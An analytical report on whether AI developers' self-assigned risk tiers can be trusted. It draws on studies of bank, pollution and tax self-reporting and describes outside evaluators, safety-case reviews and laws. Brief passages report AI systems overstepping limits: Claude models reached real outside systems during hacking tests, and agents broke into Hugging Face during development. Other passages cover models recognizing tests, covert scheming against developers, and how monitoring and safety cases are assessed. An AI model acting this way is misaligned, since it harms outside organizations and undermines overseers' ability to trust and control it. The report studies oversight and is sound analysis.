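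The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader survey that avoids some of these problems but answers a different question. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The reviewers criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including the lack of data on AI research, and asked Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable.

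These grades reflect how well a company tests and what it discloses, but a company with a careful process can still assign a model to the wrong tier. The index also reported that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, meaning that leaders' reassuring statements about safety did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That mismatch could exist even at a company that rates every model correctly.

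Precautionary ratings also make bias harder to detect. Anthropic gave Opus 4 a higher level of protection than it could show was necessary, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in biology. If later studies find that those models were less dangerous than their tiers implied, the companies will have erred towards caution. Suppose a developer rates ten borderline models high in biology and another ten low in AI research. If half the models in each group belong in the higher tier, it has overrated five and underrated five. Its errors cancel out on average, even though it consistently errs high in biology and low in AI research. Anyone looking for bias therefore has to check each category separately.

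The main difficulty is that nobody knows the correct tier for most of these models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to providing one, because METR staff spent 11 weeks on the question and saw nonpublic data. But its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, which puts them on both sides of the threshold of two. The report also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot narrow the range by checking METR's work.

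## Self-reported risk in banking, pollution control and corporate tax

Like AI developers, banks and factories report on risks they create and save money when the reported figure is low. They are easier to check, because other people can measure their losses and emissions afterwards. In corporate tax, a company wants to show shareholders a high profit and the tax authority a low one, much as AI developers are suspected of rating their own models high on AGI and low on risk.

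### Banks' trading losses

Regulators make banks fund part of their business with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders bear losses first. Capital is expensive, and a bank with riskier assets needs more of it. Because outsiders struggle to judge a large bank's risks, regulators let it estimate them with its own models.

A bank reports the value at risk from its trading, which is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules of the 2000s, a bank in good standing had to hold capital equal to three times this figure, after scaling it up to ten days. A bank whose true ten-day figure was $100 million therefore needed $300 million of capital. If it reported $80 million, it needed only $240 million.

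Regulators check the reports by counting breaches, the days on which losses exceed the reported figure. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 80% of its true value at risk will have about eight breaches in a 250-day year instead of two or three. Five breaches bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which reaches four at ten breaches. The penalty is mild, because even at the top multiplier a bank that still understated its risk by 20% would need $320 million in capital, only $20 million more than an honest bank. However, the regulator could also forbid the bank to use its own model.

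Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They roughly estimated that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%. Riskier trading alone would not explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, and its losses should still exceed that figure one day in 100.

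Some banks might have had poor models when they ran short of capital, for instance in 2008. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the threshold for closer scrutiny. Banks with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters could expect the scrutiny anyway, so they had less to lose from another breach. They averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The first group had only 24 observations, and banks with many past breaches are also more likely to have bad models. But the difference was still large (2.48 against 0.50) when the comparison was limited to banks with two to seven past breaches, whose models were probably more alike.

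The banks seem to have overstated their risks in calm years and understated them in the financial crisis. Accurate reports would have produced about 0.63 breaches a quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Their average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes them look honest overall. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortage of capital was associated with 4.35 extra breaches instead of about one.

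An AI developer's ratings could follow the same pattern. Precautionary ratings that a developer gave when safeguards were a small burden are weak evidence of how it will rate models when it is short of money or behind a rival.

### Banks' loan estimates

Germany's move to new capital rules in 2007 was a better test of what happens when a private estimate begins to have financial consequences. The rules let a bank use its own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a higher estimate meant the bank had to hold more capital. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose this option, and they made about half of the loans in the data.

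Regulators approved the banks' risk models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank's estimates determined its required capital for only some of its loans. Two banks often lent to the same firm when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

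Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. If capital had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more for these loans, an increase of 76%. An unexpected recession can make honest estimates too low, so this figure is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison of two estimates for one firm, where both banks faced the same recession. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew those loans were risky.

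For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have altered existing figures, since an old loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also worse where the rules gave banks more discretion.

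*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos (2018), found a similar bias among banks that had made a loan together. Those with less capital reported lower risks.

The German study matters for AI because regulators had checked the models beforehand. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and validate it every year after approval. Similarly, a test of dangerous capabilities might work well while its results have no consequences and get worse once a high score requires safeguards, and approving the developer's test in advance would not prevent this.

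The effect was smaller for borrowers that also had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to understate risks when regulators could check their estimates against another figure. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this is weak evidence that outside classification helps.

Researchers could copy the German design if several laboratories rated the same AI model against the same threshold and only its developer had to pay for the safeguards. Consistently lower risk ratings from developers would be good evidence of bias. But showing a consistent difference would require many models, and the largest developers release only a few major ones a year.

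### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not work for a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its license.

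For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants. They assigned 233 plants at random to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. To find out what the plants really emitted, they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements at the same outlets.

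Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit required no action and attracted less attention than an implausibly low one.

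The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 that plants paid under the old system.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

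False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement was not just a result of better auditors joining it. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The difference in averages is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

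All the plants in the reformed system received every change, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would do little, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit. The old average fee was well below that cost, so many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. Without checks, an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee or take a bribe.

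There is some evidence on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. But all the auditors in the reformed system got the new pay terms at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate soon after engineers rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that rechecking improves accuracy by itself.

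A law that only required AI developers to hire an auditor would resemble Gujarat's original system. The experiment is a good reason to expect problems with such a law, but it does not show that any one of the four changes would fix them on its own.

Repeat measurement would work for AI test scores, since a second team could run the same test on the same version of a model. It would be less useful for checking the model's tier, because two honest evaluators could give the model the same score and still disagree about whether it matches a mid-career research engineer. Gujarat's pollution limit was easier to check. The legal maximum for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter of smoke, and honest engineers with the same instruments should broadly agree on whether a plant exceeds it.

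Clustering just below the limit is also worth looking for in AI. OpenAI placed Astra's score on the bug test below a threshold it did not publish, and Anthropic's estimate of its own speedup was just under two. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and because models improve in small steps, an honest developer will also have some that fall just short. The researchers in Gujarat could show that the clustering was false because they had the engineers' readings.

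### Two versions of a company's profit

A company calculates its profit once for shareholders and again for the tax authority. The first figure, book income, should show how the business performed. The second, taxable income, follows rules that governments write to raise revenue and encourage things such as investment. Suppose a company earns $120 million in a year before the cost of a new $100 million machine that will last ten years. It spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, so its book income is $110 million. If tax law lets it deduct the whole cost at once, its taxable income is $20 million, and both figures are correct.

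The gap between book income and taxable income widened quickly in the United States in the 1990s, though the gap does not prove dishonesty. Book income rose from about 1.25 times taxable income early in the decade to more than 1.8 times by its end, according to *Book-tax Conformity and Capital Structure* (Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin, 2016). Some people blamed executives who inflated profits to raise the value of their shares, and others blamed tax shelters, but nobody fully established the cause.

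One proposed remedy was book-tax conformity, which would make companies report the same income, or at least closer figures, to shareholders and tax authorities. Hanlon (2021), in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms*, quotes the journalist Alan Murray, who argued that executives who overstated income to fool shareholders would "pay higher taxes as a result". This is an example of the mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described.

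A US tax reform in 1986 made it possible to test this. Some companies had been calculating their tax on a cash basis, which counts income when the money arrives. The reform required those with sales above $5 million to count income when they earned it, as they already did in their accounts. In *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008) compared these companies with others the change did not affect. They judged how informative a company's reported earnings were by how closely its share returns followed them.

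The link between these companies' earnings and returns weakened significantly compared with the other companies. If conformity had only stopped them from exaggerating, their earnings should have become more informative. Hanlon notes that an earlier study of the same change had found companies delaying income in their accounts, which also delayed tax. Managers normally use their discretion over the accounts partly to tell investors what they know about the business. Once a higher profit meant more tax, a low figure could reflect either a bad year or an effort to save tax.

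Blaylock and colleagues found that the affected companies' leverage, a measure of borrowing, then rose by 6.4% compared with other companies in the same industries, and that shareholders demanded higher returns. One would expect this if shareholders trusted the earnings less. However, few companies had to make the switch, so they may not have been typical. Most comparisons between countries have found that conformity makes earnings less informative, but results differ on whether it reduces manipulation.

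The 1986 reform also taxed the gap directly. From 1987 to 1989, a company whose book income exceeded its base for a special minimum tax had to add half the difference to that base, so a company with book income of $100 million and a base of $40 million had to add $30 million. According to Hanlon, five studies found that companies likely to owe this tax reported lower profits to shareholders. One estimate of the fall is 17% in the first year. The size is disputed, partly because unusually wide gaps tend to narrow without any new tax.

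A regulator that penalized AI developers for claiming more than their risk tiers imply might get a similar response. A developer can close the gap by raising the tier or toning down the claim, and toning down the claim is usually easier. The public could then lose useful information. Critics were able to question Astra's self-improvement tier largely because OpenAI had published detailed figures on how much research its agents did, and OpenAI might have kept those figures private if publishing them had risked a fine.

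The penalty might also fail to stop the boldest claims. Hanlon recalls a study which found that companies that had committed accounting fraud paid an average of 11 cents in tax on each dollar of invented profit. They accepted the cost because they needed the profits to look real. A developer close to running out of money might similarly accept expensive safeguards to protect a claim that was attracting investors.

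The comparison with tax has a basic weakness, because an AGI claim and a biology tier measure different things. Both income figures are in dollars and describe the same year's business, so an accountant can trace the difference between them item by item. Nobody could do this for the AGI claim and the biology tier. It would be more practical for self-improvement, where a developer could state how much of its research a model does and how much would meet the threshold, then explain the difference. This should do less damage than forcing the two figures to match, since they could still differ.

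### When nobody can check later

The studies of banks and factories depend on comparing each report with a true figure that becomes available soon afterward. A similar figure exists for AI test scores, but mostly not for risk tiers or claims about AGI.

| What the firm reports | What can show whether it was right | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's value at risk | Its trading losses | Days to months |
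| A borrower's chance of default | The share of similar borrowers who default | A year |
| A factory's emissions | A second reading at the same outlet | About ten days |
| An AI model's test score | Another team running the same test | Days or weeks |
| An AI model's risk tier | Trials with people, or actual harm | Months, or never |
| A model's distance from AGI | Nothing that people agree on | No end date |

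Banks also make so many loans that errors in their risk estimates become obvious. If a bank has 10,000 borrowers and puts each one's chance of default at 0.38% a year, it should expect 38 defaults a year. If the true chance is ten times higher, it will see about 380.

Suppose instead that an AI developer estimates a 0.1% chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, when the real chance is 1%. Even after 100 such models, there is a 37% chance that no catastrophe will have happened, in which case the estimate will still look plausible. If one does happen, the evidence will have come too late to prevent it. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because they are common and victims often discover them, although it can be hard to tell which AI model an attacker used.

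Waiting would not settle the AGI claims either. Even if everyone agreed in 2030 that some new system was AGI, Brockman could say he meant something else by the term in 2026.

The size of the effects in these studies is also a poor guide to AI. Researchers went to Gujarat knowing that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable, so the 29% figure comes from a system that was already failing. Banks and factories gain nothing by reporting high risk, whereas a high cybersecurity rating can help to sell a model. The studies are therefore a better guide to biology tiers than to cybersecurity tiers.

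## What outside evaluators can see and have found

The engineers who checked the auditors in Gujarat could measure the same smoke the auditors had measured. An outside evaluator of AI needs access to the same version of the model the developer tested. To judge a risk tier, the evaluator also needs much of the developer's internal evidence. Evaluators got far more access to both in 2026 than before, but the leading developers still assign their own tiers, and they don't need an outsider's agreement before a tier takes effect.

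### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. It says their results "supplement" the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can weigh them as it likes. In its reply to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

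The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with the developers. Neither can block a release or assign a tier. The UK institute's tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at multi-step attacks, but Anthropic has no cyber tiers, so there was no rating to confirm or dispute. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Fixing such flaws makes a product safer, but finding them is little help in checking its tier, because OpenAI's tiers measure what a model can do before safeguards.

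Outside testing can also cause harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* recounts three incidents in which Claude models reached the real systems of outside organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet while the models treated them as a simulation. Anthropic found the incidents about five months after the first one occurred, by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

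Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it, and many risks depend on the company's own monitoring, which testing the model can't reveal. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught them.

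Late testing is a particular problem when the risk is self-improvement, because the model may already have helped build its successor by the time an outsider tests the version for sale.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The exercise showed that four competitors would give the same outside evaluator access to their internal models at the same time. Such access could help an evaluator compare the companies' risk tiers, but METR did not use it for that.

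### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into each category. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

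These terms were better than the older ones, under which METR had begun a review that it published five days after the announcement. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

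In its larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a general problem with deep access, because the best evidence about self-improvement often describes how to do it, so an evaluator who sees more can publish a smaller share of it. Readers then have to trust METR, which is still better than having only the developer's word, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

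Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on tests, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was still limited.

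*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

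METR's conclusions nonetheless embarrassed Anthropic, which would be surprising if Anthropic controlled its evaluator. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR doesn't depend on money from the company it examines, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its wording without noticing.

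### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. The access it announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was narrower.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
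| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | In the first phase, it can examine only that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of alignment are | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These assessments are about alignment, monitoring and safeguards. None will check a risk tier, because OpenAI's tiers measure capability. The assessments also leave out self-improvement, the category in which outsiders most need OpenAI's internal data.

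OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo Research as saying that OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential.

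A delay can matter as much as a redaction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If an evaluator needs six weeks to test a model and another month to write up the results, even a short delay could mean the report describes a model OpenAI has already replaced.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms of an outside assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to work with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased. OpenAI pays for the computing power but not for the work, and it approves which Transluce staff take part. It also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and expects broader access in a second assessment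 in 2027.

The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to oversee the company independently, will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This lets an outside evaluator privately raise even results it can't publish with people who can challenge management, but the public won't know whether the committee acted on those results.

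NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

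Mowshowitz welcomed the program and thought OpenAI had picked four good organizations, but he concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down.

### Who may speak to evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators things that documents may leave out, such as which tests a team dropped or whether anyone objected to a tier. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can share this information.

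On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

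The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden staff to share, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

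The firings could discourage other employees whichever account is right. If ten people know that a tier is false, and fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking out from 3% to 1%, the chance that at least one speaks out falls from about 26% to about 10%.

The November agreements set clearer rules. Apollo Research can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and can ask OpenAI to approve more. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Approved employees should have less reason to worry that they will lose their job for answering a question. But an employee who wants to report a false tier may not be approved, and could then discuss it with Apollo only if OpenAI knew they were in contact.

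The rule on confirming statements has a similar weakness. If an employee told Apollo that a team had stopped a test early, Apollo would need either OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof, such as the test's logs, before it could publish the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what the employee had said.

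### Outside findings and developers' ratings

Outside evaluators have published findings on several of the ratings described earlier. They rarely name the tier they would have chosen, so most of the table's last column is inferred from their results.

| Outsider and subject | Developer's rating | Would the outsider have chosen another tier? |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra, biology | High, as a precaution | Probably not |
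| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Critical | Possibly a lower one |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below threshold | No, but it found the evidence inadequate |
| METR on Anthropic's models of July 2026, AI research | Below threshold | Possibly a higher one |
| Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unable to do severe harm by scheming | They disputed the argument and did not choose a tier |

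SecureBio's results are consistent with OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology. Astra set records on some of SecureBio's tests and made no progress on others, which gives little reason to expect a Critical rating. But SecureBio measured the model's knowledge, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much the model helps novices, so the tests can't show whether the precaution was necessary.

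Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also ran its own trials against a browser and an operating system. An outsider who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated the model High, a lower tier than OpenAI chose.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

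In November, METR came closer to contradicting a rating when it said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold for AI research. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3, well below the threshold of 2, or by one near 3, well above it. An outside body assigning the tier would therefore have faced the same difficulty as Anthropic.

The review of Google DeepMind concerned a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

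1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised its clarity and the decision to publish it, but found that DeepMind had not established the first step, that a model needs great stealth to do severe harm. If a model can do such harm without great stealth, a poor score on a stealth test doesn't show that it is safe.

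The reviewers gave two examples of large losses from mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both losses happened because software had privileged access to important systems and ordinary controls failed.

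The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that both examples were accidents, while its argument was about a model deliberately acting against its developers. But DeepMind based the first step of that argument partly on the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample.

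The reviewers also could not tell what DeepMind's conclusion covered. The company had not defined severe harm or said whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a research team or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap they found in the reasoning does not show that the model was dangerous.

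All six reviewers worked mainly from public documents, with little help from DeepMind. Outsiders can therefore find serious faults in a rating without internal access, as long as the developer publishes its argument. They need that access to check whether the supporting evidence is complete.

### Outside scores for general ability

No outsider certifies AGI either. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have done so, but AGI no longer has any role in the contract. Outsiders do measure abilities that people associate with AGI, and their results have partly supported the developers.

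The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The Next Web quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt describing this as "effectively reaching human parity". It concludes that Brockman's remark about the AGI era had more support than such claims usually get, but notes that the remark was worth money when he made it.

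GPT-6.2 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize verified a score of 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Both companies could therefore truthfully advertise their results, OpenAI as the first perfect score and Anthropic as the higher score under the same conditions.

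The 70.3% is the right figure for comparing developers, since that requires a common setup. The 100% is more useful for assessing danger, which depends on the most a model can do with good support. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported.

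Even a perfect score on the games would not establish AGI, because they test how quickly a player learns new rules, which is only one part of what most definitions require. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first version of the ARC tests, François Chollet, who created them, wrote that passing that version did not amount to achieving AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. Anyone with access to a model can run suitable tests and add up the points. The paper scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%.

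GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A single total hides such a gap, since a model with full marks for everything else would score 90%. That model would still be unable to remember last week's work, which would disqualify it from many jobs. Altman had made much the same criticism at GPT-5's launch, telling reporters that the model lacked something important because it did not keep learning from new experience.

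The 57% score doesn't cover Astra, which came out a year later. Outsiders could run the same kinds of tests on Astra without OpenAI's internal data, but they would need that data to assess the self-improvement tier. They would still have to choose the tests and justify giving all ten abilities equal weight. But if they published a score for each ability, they could compare specific results with OpenAI's claim, and OpenAI would have no right to edit those results.

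## Laws, audits and common thresholds

Outside evaluators still need a developer's permission to examine its internal evidence. A law could give them the right to see that evidence, but the laws now in force mostly require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. How much such laws improve risk tiers depends on which choices they leave to the developer and how the developer makes them.

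### What the laws require

Three laws bear most directly on risk tiers.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Risk tiers | Developers that sign the code must define measurable tiers | Developers must publish how they set and assess thresholds | Similar to California |
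| Outside assessment | Signatories must use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developers must disclose any they have had | Similar to California |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government has opposed state laws like this one, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

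The EU rules restrict developers' choices the most. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code's provision on tiers, reproduced by METR, requires at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer meets that condition in cybersecurity, because Astra reached Critical, the framework's top tier. OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier to meet its European obligations, unless its separate Frontier Governance Framework already has one. A developer could satisfy the code by setting a tier so high that no model will reach it for years.

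Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, though the developer still assigns the tier. They are exempt if a new model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for evaluators and find nobody suitable.

California does not require a developer to have several tiers. The developer must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. It must also summarize any outside evaluations in its public reports, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But the law does not require such evaluations, so a developer that expects an unwelcome finding has a reason to avoid them.

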